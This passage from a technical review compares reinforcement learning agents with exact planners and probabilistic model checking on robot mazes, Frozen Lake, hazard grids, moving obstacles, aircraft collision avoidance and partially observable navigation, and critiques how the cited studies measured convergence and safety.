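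| Method | Run time (s) | Start value optimal after (s) | Runs with all values optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε = 0 | 0.334 | 0.172 | 0% |
| Q-learning, ε = 0.5 | 0.644 | 0.252 | 0% |
| Q-learning, ε = 0.75 | 1.087 | 0.350 | 76% |
| Q-learning, ε = 0.9 | 0.619 | 0.486 | 100% |
| Q-learning, ε = 1 | 1.884 | 1.284 | 100% |
| Model-free value iteration | 0.056 | – | – |
| Model-free Dijkstra | 0.0025 | – | – |

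Model-free Dijkstra was about 135 times faster than greedy Q-learning (ε = 0) and used about 23 times fewer actions. Compared with Q-learning at ε = 0.9, the fastest setting that always got every value right, it was about 250 times faster and used about 46 times fewer actions.

The ratio of 135 depends on the episode limit, because greedy Q-learning never got every value right and its run time is the time that 1,000 episodes take. A higher limit would have made the ratio larger. Greedy Q-learning had the correct value for the start after 0.172 seconds, about 70 times Dijkstra's total run time. Much of the gap is also between the two planning algorithms, since Dijkstra's algorithm was over 20 times faster than model-free value iteration, which was only 6 times faster than greedy Q-learning. Dijkstra's algorithm has no direct counterpart once moves can slip, so the sixfold gap is the better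 guide to what follows.

In this setup, a greedy agent (ε = 0) still finds the goal because all table entries start equal and each move carries a penalty, so moves it has tried look worse than moves it hasn't. It therefore keeps choosing untried moves until it reaches the goal. How well this works depends on the maze. In Problem 3, the greedy agent first reached the goal after about 1,600 moves, and a randomly moving agent after about 45,000. In Problem 0, which is open ground, the random agent was quicker, taking about 1,640 moves against 2,130.

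### Adding slips

For the stochastic tests, Georgiev and colleagues defined a "predictability factor", the chance that a move goes as commanded. The remaining probability, the slip probability, is split evenly among the other possible moves and staying put. An agent can no longer learn the map by trying each move once, and in these tests they gave value iteration a perfect transition model. The Q-learner still had to learn from its own moves, with the limit raised to 3,000 episodes.

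They varied three settings: the predictability, the learning rate η and the exploration rate ε. With a predictability of 0.999 and η = 0.99, the results were:

| Method | Problem 1, run time (s) | All values converged | Problem 10, run time (s) | All values converged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ε = 0 | 0.41 | 0% | 0.95 | 0% |
| Q-learning, ε = 0.5 | 0.76 | 0% | 1.92 | 0% |
| Q-learning, ε = 0.75 | 0.52 | 100% | 0.98 | 100% |
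| Q-learning, ε = 0.9 | 0.28 | 100% | 0.66 | 100% |
| Q-learning, ε = 1 | 0.41 | 100% | 2.26 | 100% |
| Asynchronous value iteration | 0.13 | – | 0.22 | – |
| Value iteration | 0.18 | – | 0.35 | – |

(Asynchronous value iteration updates one state at a time and uses each new number immediately.)

Slips are rare under these conditions. When each move succeeds with probability 0.999, the robot completes a 64-move route without slipping 94% of the time. At 0.99, the figure is 53%, and the additional slips were enough to stop convergence. None of the settings reported for Problems 1 and 10 produced all the correct values, and raising the limit to 5,000 or 10,000 episodes didn't help. With purely random exploration, the average distance from the optimal values stayed nearly constant during training, which suggests that the table was settling on the wrong values.

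The likely reason is the learning rate of 0.99, which makes each table entry depend almost entirely on the latest outcome. Each slip adds a move or two, so on a 64-move route slips increase the expected length by roughly a tenth of a move when each move succeeds with probability 0.999, and by about one move when that probability is 0.99. A table that mostly records slip-free moves is therefore nearly right at the higher probability but visibly wrong at the lower one.

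Noise also biases the table, because Q-learning builds each target from the lowest entry in the next cell. Suppose two moves both have a true cost of 10, but each entry is independently equally likely to be 9 or 11. The lower of the two is 9 three times out of four, so the target averages 9.5. More episodes don't remove this bias if the noise never shrinks.

Smaller learning rates did work on simpler mazes. At a predictability of 0.9, η = 0.1 with random exploration converged everywhere on Problems 8 and 16. At a predictability of 0.7 it did not, and Georgiev and colleagues had to decrease the rate with the number of visits n, as 1/n^0.7. At a predictability of 0.5, this decaying rate still worked on Problem 16, where the shortest route takes only 5 moves, but no exponent they tried worked on Problem 8. This schedule guarantees convergence only in the limit, so 3,000 episodes may have been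 too few.

Frozen Lake's predictability, by the same measure, is 1/3.

### Three meanings of convergence

"Q-learning failed to converge at 0.99" sounds like a verdict on its usefulness, but the same runs often produced excellent routes. Georgiev and colleagues ask three separate questions: whether the agent finds a way to the goal, whether the value of the start cell is optimal, and whether the value of every cell is optimal. At a predictability of 0.99, no row below reached the third standard, and the first two came apart:

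| Maze and settings | Runs with optimal start value | Shortest and longest path |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, η = 0.5, ε = 0 | 100% | 28 and 34 |
| Problem 1, η = 0.5, ε = 0.5 | 32% | 28 and 31 |
| Problem 1, η = 0.99, ε = 1 | 0% | 28 and 32 |
| Problem 1, η = 0.99, ε = 0.5 | 0% | 28 and 1,474 |
| Problem 1, value iteration | – | 28 and 31 |
| Problem 10, η = 0.5, ε = 0.5 | 100% | 64 and 68 |
| Problem 10, η = 0.99, ε = 0.5 | 99% | 64 and 3,689 |
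| Problem 10, value iteration | – | 64 and 70 |

In the third row, the start value was never right, yet the longest path was only one move longer than value iteration's. The policy depends on which entry in each cell is the lowest, so a table whose entries are all wrong by a similar amount can still give the right policy. On Problem 10 with η = 0.99 and ε = 0.5, by contrast, the start value reached its optimum in 99 of 100 runs, but at least one trip took 3,689 moves.

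A slip that pushes the robot off the route it knows would explain such a long trip. The agent has visited the cells along its usual path many times but the cells beside it much less, so after a slip it may wander through cells where its estimates are poor. The most extreme case came at the milder setting of 0.999, where greedy Q-learning on Problem 10 had an optimal start value in every run but a longest path of 27,731 moves. The longest path for each of the other settings was 66 or 67 moves. Wandering only wastes time in a maze without hazards, but near a hazard, a wrong action matters most in the cells the robot reaches by slipping.

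On Problem 15, too, the assessment of Q-learning depends on which standard is reported. At a predictability of 0.99, Georgiev and colleagues tested it with every combination of four learning rates and six values of ε. None of the 24 combinations met the third standard, getting every value right, in any run. With η = 0.5, the start value was optimal in all runs for every ε. With η = 0.99, it was optimal in 90% of runs for ε = 0 and in none for the other five values. Yet the paths were about as short as those from value iteration, taking 22 to 26 moves under every combination, compared with 22 to 24.

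### How much faster the planner was

Georgiev and colleagues write that methods like value iteration converge about two orders of magnitude faster than RL in the stochastic setting. The gap in their run times at 0.999 is much smaller, with the best converging Q-learner taking 2.2 times as long as asynchronous value iteration on Problem 1 and 3.0 times as long on Problem 10. If only the optimal start value is needed, greedy Q-learning was faster on Problem 1, where it had that value after 0.09 seconds, before value iteration had finished.

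Runtime ratios near 100 appear at 0.99. With random exploration on Problem 1, Q-learning ran for about 15.5 seconds and asynchronous value iteration for 0.16 seconds. But those Q-learning runs stopped at the episode limit without converging, so the 15.5 seconds can't support a claim about speed of convergence.

Computing time is also an odd basis for comparison here, because only the Q-learner has to move the robot. Of the Q-learners that always converged on Problem 15 at 0.999, the one that used the fewest moves needed about 153,000. A simulator runs these in under a second, but a real robot making one move per second would need about 43 hours. The planner would still take 0.09 seconds, because it only does arithmetic. However, someone has to supply its transition model, and the experiment doesn't count that work.

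The obstacles in these mazes only block movement. A robot that bumps into one loses only time, so the study provides no evidence about constraint satisfaction.

### Frozen Lake, where the best answer is known

Frozen Lake does have hazards, and its standard 4 by 4 map is small enough to solve by hand. With the usual slips (1/3 in the intended direction and 1/3 to each side), the best probability of reaching the goal from each cell, in seventeenths, is:

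```
14   14   14   14
14    H    9    H
14   14   13    H
 H   15   16    G
```

The start is the top left cell, so the best possible success probability is 14/17, or about 0.82. The numbers are easy to check. In the cell marked 16, the best command is down. The robot then stays put at the edge, slips left to 15, or slips right into the goal, which counts as 17. The average of 16, 15 and 17 is 16.

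Researchers often test learners on this map without stating the optimum, which makes their results hard to judge. *COOL-MC* (2022), which describes a tool that combines RL with the model checker Storm, gives exact probabilities for a trained agent. After 100,000 episodes, a neural-network policy had a 0.18 probability of falling into the water and, from the cell marked 13, a 0.76 probability of reaching the goal. The optimal probabilities are 3/17 ≈ 0.176 and 13/17 ≈ 0.765, so the agent matched the planner's result to two decimal places.

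Shorter training gives lower success rates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Buffered Quantile Objectives* (2026) trains a deep agent for 5,000 episodes on the same map, alongside a reference learner that builds a model from its samples. Over the last 50 episodes, the average reward, which here is the success rate, was between 0.63 and 0.69 for the deep agent, depending on its objective, and between 0.64 and 0.71 for the reference learner. In a single run, an average over 50 episodes has a standard error of about 0.07, so the differences between the two mean little. Also, 0.82 is not quite the right target, because Gymnasium ends each episode on this map after 100 moves.

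The model-building learner and the deep agent differed more in how soon they became competent. The study also counts the episodes in which the current policy's success probability is below an achievable threshold. This count was about 10 for the model-building learner and 400 for the deep agent. For two standard deep methods, PPO and TRPO, it was about 3,300 and 5,000, so TRPO never crossed the threshold. However, none of these methods was a planner that had been given a model.

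Two other studies check reinforcement learning against exact calculations. *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (2019) trains a Q-learner on temporal-logic tasks in a grid where moves go as commanded 85% of the time. It reports that the learned probabilities of satisfying the task approached and eventually matched PRISM's. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives* (2024) uses dynamic programming to evaluate policies at various stages of training. In that study, a model-based approach computed the optimal policy faster than the model-free learners on problems with fewer than about 5,000 states.

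Learners can also fail completely. Raviv and Kugler (2023), in *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods*, trained Q-learning agents on Frozen Lake maps of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells, with slip rates from 0 to 0.3, and used PRISM to compute each policy's success probability. Plain Q-learning's success probability was near zero in every case, even without slipping, so the agents probably had trouble finding the goal at all. Frozen Lake normally gives no reward before the goal, so an agent that hasn't reached it has no reward to learn from. In Georgiev and colleagues' mazes, by contrast, move penalties push the agent towards untried cells.

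Raviv and Kugler then added a second, non-probabilistic model checker, which examined the agent's greedy policy and supplied trajectories for the agent to learn from. Success rose considerably, although the scale of their chart ends at 0.5. They don't report the highest achievable probability of success for these maps, which PRISM could have computed from the same model, so a success rate of 0.4 could be poor or close to the best possible.

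On these maps, the planner can choose a strategy that is much slower than necessary. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) describes a Frozen Lake example in which a strategy with the best possible probability of success needs 345 steps on average, while other strategies with the same probability need 34. This can happen on the 4 by 4 map because seven of its cells have the same value, 14/17, so wandering among them is not penalized when the query is only about eventually reaching the goal. If such a strategy were tested in a simulator that stops after 100 moves, it would fail much more often than its proved probability suggests. Discounting helps in this case, because an RL agent with a discount factor below 1 earns a higher return by reaching the goal sooner.

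### A grid that counts violations

Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026), in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, measured goal and violation probabilities exactly, but for three learners and no planner. Their grid has a wall of three hazards between the start and the goal:

```
.   .   .   .   .
.   .   H   .   .
S   .   H   .   G
.   .   H   .   .
.   .   .   .   .
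```

The shortest safe route goes around the wall in 8 moves. At every step the agent chooses a direction and one of two modes. In Normal mode the robot moves as commanded with probability 0.7, slips to each side with probability 0.1, and goes backwards or stays put with probability 0.05 each. In Shield mode the chance of moving as commanded drops to 0.6, but any move that would enter a hazard leaves the robot where it is, so violations are impossible as long as the agent picks Shield.

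The three learners were Lin and colleagues' own method, Q-SCC, and two earlier methods, RCRL and RESPO. Each trained for 150,000 moves with each of 100 random seeds. Lin and colleagues then switched exploration off and calculated the probability that each policy would reach the goal or a hazard within 60 decisions.

| Learner | Goal probability | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Q-SCC | "substantial" | 0 |
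| RCRL | lower than Q-SCC | "high" |
| RESPO | lower than Q-SCC | "high" |

Apart from the zero probability, the probabilities appear only as bars in a chart. The zero is an average over 100 seeds, and probabilities can't be negative, so none of the 100 Q-SCC policies could enter a hazard within the 60 decisions.

Lin and colleagues publish every transition probability, so we can estimate how well a planner would do. A planner that always picks Shield has a violation probability of 0 and, without a deadline, reaches the goal with probability 1. With the 60-decision limit, its chance of arriving in time is still above 0.9, because each decision moves the robot one step closer with probability at least 0.6 and one step further away with probability at most 0.3.

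Normal mode can't match this even with the best choice of directions. To get around the wall, the robot must pass through a cell directly beside a hazard, where it slips into the hazard with probability 0.1 and gets past with probability 0.7. Otherwise it stays or falls back and has to try again, so its chance of ending in the hazard is at least 0.1/0.8, or one in eight.

The test therefore mainly measures whether a learner discovers that it should use the switch. Q-SCC is built to do this by keeping a separate table that estimates how each choice affects the robot's long-run chance of avoiding hazards, assuming the worst choice of direction. It picks the mode from that table and uses a second, slower table for the route. RCRL and RESPO had the same two modes, but they trade reward against safety with a Lagrange multiplier, and Lin and colleagues themselves say RCRL was designed for environments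 without randomness. Both also optimize discounted objectives, while Q-SCC minimizes an average cost.

The count of zero violations has two limits. Lin and colleagues prove that the policy Q-SCC converges to is safe, but they state that the proof doesn't cover exploration or any finite amount of training. They also don't count violations during training. Q-SCC picks a random mode on 10% of its training moves, and half of those picks are Normal, so the robot was exposed to the hazards throughout the 150,000 moves.

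### Comparisons between different problems

Two further studies present a planner and a learner side by side, but in each the two sides faced different tasks.

*Constructive Symbolic Reinforcement Learning via Intuitionistic Logic and Goal-Chaining Inference* (Patrascu, 2025) compares a logic-based planner with a Q-learner on a grid with keys and locked doors. The planner was given the rules, such as "a robot with the key can pass this door", and chained them together until it had a proof that the goal was reachable. It made no invalid moves and needed no training. The Q-learner, which was not given the rules, made hundreds of invalid moves, such as trying a locked door without a key, and took thousands of episodes to learn a good policy.

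The count of invalid moves mostly reflects whether a method was given the rules. If Patrascu had given the Q-learner a list of the moves allowed in each state, a common technique, its count would also have been zero, and the interesting question would have been how long it took to find the route. Trying a locked door also isn't a violation like entering a hazard, since the robot just stays where it is. Nothing in this grid is random, so the result doesn't carry over to a robot that slips.

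The printed planner tries each permitted neighbour in turn and returns the first path that reaches the goal. That path may not be the shortest, although Patrascu reports optimal paths. The planner also doesn't check for cells it has already visited, so it could move back and forth between two open cells forever. The program that produced the results presumably differs from the printed version.

The other study tests simulated robots that move freely among round obstacles, not on a grid. Banu, Sharief and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Robot Navigation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Obstacle Avoidance*, report a success rate of over 95% for value iteration and 88.5% for deep RL. Read quickly, this looks like a win for planning by about seven percentage points. The set-ups behind the two numbers have little in common:

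| | "Value iteration" | Deep RL |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | moves in any direction | steers, and can't move sideways |
| Task | reach a position | reach a position and face the right way |
| Test scenes | the scene it trained in | 300 random scenes |
| Success | over 95% of starting points | 88.5% on average |

The 95% comes from one crowded scene with 10 to 14 fixed obstacles, after 31 minutes of simulated time. The same method reached 100% in a scene with two obstacles. The deep RL agent, which used soft actor-critic (SAC), faced new obstacles and targets in each test scene. It succeeded every time in most scenes and failed every time in about three. Unfamiliar rooms are harder to navigate than a room the robot has already spent half an hour in, so the two percentages can't be used to rank the methods.

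The first method learns its values online from the robot's own movements, so it isn't a planner in the usual sense, and both columns describe RL. Banu and colleagues also took the value-iteration results from another publication, which they themselves describe as being about the gap between simulation and reality. The steering robot moves deterministically, so its test involves no slipping.

Banu and colleagues' comparison of two deep RL methods, SAC and DDPG, has a similar gap. They conclude that SAC beat DDPG by 18 to 22% on unseen scenes, but they left DDPG out of the 300-scene test because its success rate was so low.

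## Moving obstacles, aircraft and larger problems

When an obstacle can move, its position becomes part of the state, because the best action depends on where it is. Junges, Jansen and colleagues, in *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans*, show how quickly such a model grows. Their robot crosses a grid on which a person is also walking. The person passes waypoints, picks up litter and tries to avoid obstacles. The state includes the robot's cell and which of 4 directions it faces, the person's cell and which of 8 directions they face, and whose turn it is to move. It also includes whether each waypoint, obstacle and piece of litter is still there, since an item disappears once the person reaches it. On an 8 by 8 grid with four items, this allows 64 × 4 × 64 × 8 × 2 × 2⁴ ≈ 4.2 million combinations, of which 2.5 million are reachable.

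Each additional item roughly doubles the number of states, and a larger grid multiplies it again:

| Grid | Items | States |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 4 | 2.5 million |
| 8 × 8 | 7 | 16 million |
| 11 × 11 | 7 | 74 million |
| 11 × 11 | 12 | 2.7 billion |
| 16 × 16 | 11 | 3.1 billion |

Researchers call this growth state explosion. Junges and colleagues analysed the models with PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM in which a second player makes some of the choices. They took the person's movement probabilities from an existing RL model of human walking. Where that model left the next move open, the second player could choose the worst move for the robot. One of the program's two engines built every model within 30 seconds, but it took 70 hours to analyse the one with 74 million states and couldn't output a policy. The other engine could output a policy but needed up to 200 hours just to build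 that model. If the time grows in proportion to the number of states, a computer that is twice as fast can handle one more piece of litter in the same time.

When the model is small enough, the planner can compute exactly how much safety is lost by crossing faster. Junges and colleagues did this with a simpler 8 by 8 model without the second player. The policy most likely to cross without a collision within 10 steps does so with probability 0.92, and within 30 steps with probability 0.93. Another policy has probabilities of 0.90 and 0.99, so a designer who accepts a loss of two percentage points on safe crossings within 10 steps gains six on those within 30. These numbers hold for the modelled person, who tends to walk in wavy lines and often leaves the grid.

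### Fifty moving obstacles

In 2019, Garg, Chiang and colleagues, in *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies to Formal Methods*, compared deep RL with stochastic reachability, a planning method for robots that move in continuous space. With a single obstacle, the state x is just the robot's position relative to the obstacle, which takes two numbers. The method works backwards from a deadline of N time steps. At the deadline, the value V_N(x) is 1 if the robot is clear of the obstacle and 0 if they have collided. For every earlier step, the value of a position without a collision is

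Vₙ(x) = max over actions u of Σ p(w) · Vₙ₊₁(x′)

where w is a possible speed of the obstacle, p(w) is its probability, and x′ is the relative position after the robot has taken action u and the obstacle has moved at speed w. A position in collision always has value 0. V₀(x) is then the best possible probability of avoiding a collision for N steps, and 1 − V₀(x) is the collision probability.

This is value iteration with a deadline, as on the two-route grid. Suppose the obstacle's next speed is 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5 m/s with probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. If the robot's best move avoids the obstacle only at the two lower speeds, and the robot is safe from then on, the value of its position is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5.

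Each additional obstacle adds two numbers to the state. If the program divides each coordinate into 100 intervals, one obstacle needs 10,000 cells, two need 100 million, and 50 need 10²⁰⁰. Garg and colleagues wanted to test a robot among 50 obstacles, which made the exact method infeasible, so they used a heuristic called APF-SR. It turns the reachability result for a single obstacle into a force that pushes the robot away, and the robot follows the combined push from all the obstacles. APF-SR is fast, but it lacks the exact method's guarantee, because a push away from one obstacle can send the robot into the path of another.

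The test area was 50 by 50 metres. The robot could stand still or move in any of 36 directions at up to 1 m/s. The obstacles had a radius of 0.5 m and moved in straight lines, either at a fixed 2.5 m/s or at a speed redrawn every 0.2 seconds from the four above. An obstacle that left the area reappeared on the opposite side.

The learner used A3C, a deep RL algorithm that trains two neural networks together. The critic estimates future reward, and the actor chooses the action. Their input was the last five scans from a laser range finder with 72 rays and a range of 5 m, so information about the obstacles' movements came only from changes in distance between scans. The reward was 0.25 for every step without a collision and −5 for a collision, which ended the episode. One collision cancelled the reward from 20 safe steps, or 4 seconds.

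Garg and colleagues measured the survival rate, which is the share of runs in which the robot went 20 seconds without a collision:

| Obstacle speeds | Deep RL | APF-SR |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 95% | 82% |
| Random | 80% | 65% |

The learner did better even though APF-SR had more information about where the obstacles were and how they moved. Its lead is probably slightly overstated, since Garg and colleagues picked the version of each policy that had the highest survival rate during training. Neither method had a guarantee, and beating APF-SR, a heuristic derived from a verified planner, is a much weaker result than beating the planner itself. The best achievable survival rate among 50 obstacles is also unknown. Some collisions are unavoidable for a robot that moves at less than half the speed of the obstacles.

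### Good estimates, worse actions

Exact collision probabilities are available for one obstacle, and Garg and colleagues used them to examine the two networks separately. They rescaled the critic's estimates to run from 0 to 1 and compared them with the exact probabilities at each position around the obstacle. In the snapshots they show, the mean squared error was 0.21 at the start of training, then rose to 0.63 because the robot first learned to approach the obstacle. It fell to 0.14 at a later stage, when the robot avoided the obstacle but ignored its motion, and to 0.005 at convergence.

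An error of 0.005 corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.07 in the collision probability. This is a close match, but much of the map is easy to get right because the robot can always escape from there.

The actor did worse. With fixed speeds, it sometimes tried to outrun an obstacle that was 2.5 times as fast as the robot. With random speeds, it sometimes seemed to move towards an oncoming obstacle. To test whether these choices led to collisions, Garg and colleagues ran the actor's policy 20 times from every starting position, for up to six steps each time. The robot collided clearly more often than under the optimal policy, especially where the two policies chose different actions.

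The test with one obstacle seems fair, even though the networks had trained among 50. On average, only about 1.6 of those 50 were within range of the laser, so the robot must often have seen a single obstacle during training.

Garg and colleagues' explanation is that the actor had failed to learn which action the critic rated highest. They tested this by removing the actor and having the robot take the critic's top-rated action. With fixed speeds, this "critic policy" collided clearly less often than the actor. With random speeds, it was only slightly better, even though its actions were very different from the actor's. The explanation therefore has good support for fixed speeds, but for random speeds the critic must have been part of the problem, as Garg and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that the obstacles' changing speeds and higher average speed (3.1 m/s) made the collision probabilities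 harder to learn. Using four times as many laser rays or changing the size and shape of the networks didn't help.

A critic that is accurate on average can still lead the agent to choose a worse action. If two neighbouring directions have collision probabilities of 0.30 and 0.33, an error of 0.07 is enough to reverse their order. By contrast, in Georgiev and colleagues' maze tests, every value was wrong but the actions were ranked correctly.

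### An aircraft table and its neural copy

Collision avoidance between two aircraft has few enough variables for a planner to compute a complete policy. ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots and tell them to climb or descend, relies on a large table computed in this way. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) studied a simplified open-source version. Its state has five variables: the altitude difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are less than 500 feet apart horizontally, and the previous advisory. Every second, the system chooses one of nine advisories, from "clear of conflict" to "climb at 2,500 feet per minute or more".

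The designers set a high penalty for a near mid-air collision, which means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and smaller penalties for alerts. Value iteration then computes a value for every advisory at each point on a grid of states. The resulting table needs a lot of memory, so earlier work had trained neural networks to reproduce its values, which cut the storage by a factor of 1,000. These networks learned from the planner's table rather than by trial and error, so they are not RL agents, but they show what a planner's policy may lose when a network replaces the table.

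For the table, Katz and colleagues computed the probability of a near collision by ordinary model checking of the fixed policy. They interpolated between grid points, which can underestimate the probability, so the result is an estimate without a guarantee.

The network accepts any combination of altitudes and speeds, so a program can't check its inputs one by one. Katz and colleagues divided the input space into cells and used a verification tool called ReluVal to find every advisory the network might give in each cell. They then calculated the probability of a near collision, assuming the worst of these advisories and, for each outcome, the worst cell it could lead to. If an outcome could lead to a cell with a near-collision probability of 0.03 or one with 0.13, they used 0.13. The result is therefore an upper bound on the network's true near-collision probability under the model.

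Large cells make the bound useless, so the program splits cells wherever the worst-case assumptions matter most. Katz and colleagues tried this first on a smaller problem, in which the other aircraft always starts out descending at 90 feet per second. They report the highest bound for any state 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation:

| Cells | Computing time (s) | Bound on near-collision probability |
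|---|---|---|
| 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

Every row uses the same network, so a bound of 1.0 is not evidence that a controller is dangerous, because the cells may be too coarse.

The full problem took about 10 days on 9 processor cores. When both aircraft start in level flight, the probability of a near collision is at most 0.0473 from 40 seconds out. Across all starting states at that time, it is at most 0.0605. The worst case occurs when both aircraft are descending fast and the other aircraft is about 660 feet below.

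Katz and colleagues compared the network's bound with the estimate for the table and with the results of 1,000 simulated flights of the network from various starting points. In the level-flight comparison, the bound was never below either estimate and stayed close to both. It was slightly higher than the table's estimate, but this doesn't show that the network is less safe, because the bound includes worst-case assumptions that could account for the whole difference. The check also exposed an error in how the researchers had generated the networks, which they say would have been easy to overlook.

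The 6% bound applies only to pairs of aircraft already on course to pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally. It also rests on pessimistic assumptions: the other aircraft takes no evasive action, the pilot responds a second late, and after an alert the aircraft accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time.

### Planners in service

ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aeroplanes, is the best-documented case of such a planner entering service. The older system, TCAS II, uses hand-written rules. In *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Maggard (2023) describes the change as a move from rules to optimized logic. The FAA's technical standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020, but by September 2023 no manufacturer had applied for certification under it.

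The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) made ACAS Xa an accepted alternative to TCAS II on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, accepts certified installations as meeting the rule. Other members of the ACAS X family, including those for drones, were not yet approved for European airspace when EUROCONTROL published its *ACAS Guide* in April 2025. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, ACAS Xa is now replacing TCAS II as airlines renew their avionics.

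This shows that regulators will accept a policy computed from a probabilistic model in a safety-critical role, but it doesn't confirm any particular collision probability. Near collisions are rare, so it would take a very long accident-free record to distinguish a good system from a slightly better one. The record would also reflect other protections. In a passage about TCAS II that Maggard quotes, the FAA treats the system as a supplement to the pilot, who has primary responsibility for avoiding collisions, and its safety assessments also count the protection from air traffic control. Katz and colleagues' bound can't confirm the collision probability for ACAS X either, because their networks are only loosely inspired by that system and the bound depends on assumptions about how both aircraft behave.

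Ground robots use similar planners. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an MDP for a mobile robot in an office building. The MDP is based on a topological map, which records places and the connections between them. This keeps the model small because its states are places rather than thousands of grid cells. They also list uses of probabilistic model checking for planning motion, assigning tasks to mobile robots, and scheduling battery charging. The list is evidence that researchers have found the method usable on robots, but it includes no field success rates to compare with the computed probabilities.

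### When the robot can't tell where it is

So far, the planner has always known the state. A real robot may have sensors that can't distinguish one corridor from another. The usual model for this is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the robot receives an observation that several states may share. The robot then needs memory. In an example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, two cells of a 3 by 2 grid look identical, and no policy without memory has any chance of reaching the goal safely, but a policy with memory can do it by going east twice and then south.

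The standard approach replaces the unknown state with a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the robot might be in. Suppose a robot in a row of identical cells moves right with probability 0.9 when commanded and otherwise stays put. After two commands, the probabilities are 0.81 that it has moved two cells, 0.18 that it has moved one and 0.01 that it hasn't moved. Further commands keep producing new beliefs, so even a tiny grid can have infinitely many.

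Safety without a deadline is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy avoids the hazards forever with more than a given probability. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proves that if such a policy exists, one with finite memory exists too. The proof shows that, except in cases with probability 0, a robot stays safe forever only if it eventually reaches a belief from which it can be certain of staying safe. A policy can therefore do almost as well by remembering enough steps to reach such a belief with nearly the same probability, then switching to a policy that is certainly safe. A search through ever larger policies would find a solution if there is one, but might run forever if there isn't.

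Chakraborty and colleagues tested three programs on five random grids of each size. A tenth of the cells were holes. The robot started in a random safe cell, couldn't tell safe cells apart, and had to avoid the holes forever. Each move succeeded with probability 0.9 and otherwise left the robot where it was.

Storm explores beliefs up to a limit, then uses simpler policies for the beliefs at the edge. On these grids, it explored millions of beliefs over four to six minutes and reported a safety probability of 0 every time. It reported 0 because it had no policy that it could show to be safe from the beliefs at the edge, so a safe policy may still exist.

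Chakraborty and colleagues' own method, CPLUS, combines sampling, learning and model checking:

1. A sampling planner called DESPOT simulates possible futures and recommends an action for a given history of observations.
2. A learning algorithm generalizes from these recommendations to a controller with a finite number of memory states.
3. Storm computes the exact safety probability of that controller, as it can for a fixed policy in an ordinary MDP.
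4. If the probability is too low, Storm returns paths that end in a hole. CPLUS looks for a point on them where the controller departs from DESPOT's recommendation and corrects it there. If it finds none, it gives up.

Any controller that CPLUS returns has passed Storm's check, so errors in the sampling can't produce a false guarantee. They can only prevent the method from finding a solution. The third program, PAYNT, searches through controllers directly, starting with the smallest. The table shows how many of the five maps each method solved at a required safety probability of more than 0.2 or 0.5:

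| Grid | Beliefs explored by Storm | Storm's result | CPLUS, 0.2 | CPLUS, 0.5 | PAYNT, 0.2 | PAYNT, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 17.8 million | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 × 10 | 10.5 million | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 15 × 15 | 5.4 million | 0 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 × 20 | 3.2 million | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

CPLUS outperformed Storm here but did clearly worse than PAYNT. When it succeeded, CPLUS took between 3 and 8 seconds on average, while PAYNT took about a hundredth of a second or less.

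PAYNT's controllers had a single memory state, and all safe cells looked the same to them. Each controller therefore had to repeat one command forever, which presumably drove the robot to an outer wall and kept it there. If a tenth of the cells are holes, a straight run from a random safe cell to the wall is clear about 82% of the time on a 5 by 5 grid and 44% on a 20 by 20 grid. This would explain why a threshold of 0.5 gets harder to meet as the grid grows, and why PAYNT, which can pick the best of the four directions, still met it on most of the largest maps.

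Discounting may have worsened CPLUS's results. DESPOT used a discount factor of 0.95, so a hole 20 moves away counts for just over a third as much as one directly ahead. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that longer-horizon problems may be more sensitive to the discount factor.

The ranking changes when a task needs more memory. In one test, the robot must go right 50 times and then down, and it has to count its moves because it can't see where it is. PAYNT found no controller within 10 minutes. CPLUS found one with 53 memory states in 139 seconds, although it had to solve a version with a 100-step deadline. Storm, which had failed on a 25-cell grid, needed only 156 beliefs and about a second to find a policy that reaches the target with probability 1.

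## Exact checks of trained agents

In the tests where the robot couldn't tell safe cells apart, Storm computed the exact safety probability of controllers that another program had produced. Researchers can check an RL agent the same way by training it, turning off learning, and then computing how it will behave instead of sampling runs.

Audits use two main techniques. Model checking combines the frozen policy with a model of the environment and computes the probability of success or violation in the resulting Markov chain. Network verification doesn't need an environment model and searches a whole region of possible inputs to a neural network for one that produces an unsafe output.

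### The chain a policy induces

*COOL-MC*, the tool that connects RL agents to Storm, builds the Markov chain starting from the initial state. It looks up the agent's action there, adds the states to which that action can lead, and repeats this for each new state until none are left. The chain therefore leaves out states that the agent never reaches. In a taxi game with 8,576 states, a trained agent's chain had only 252.

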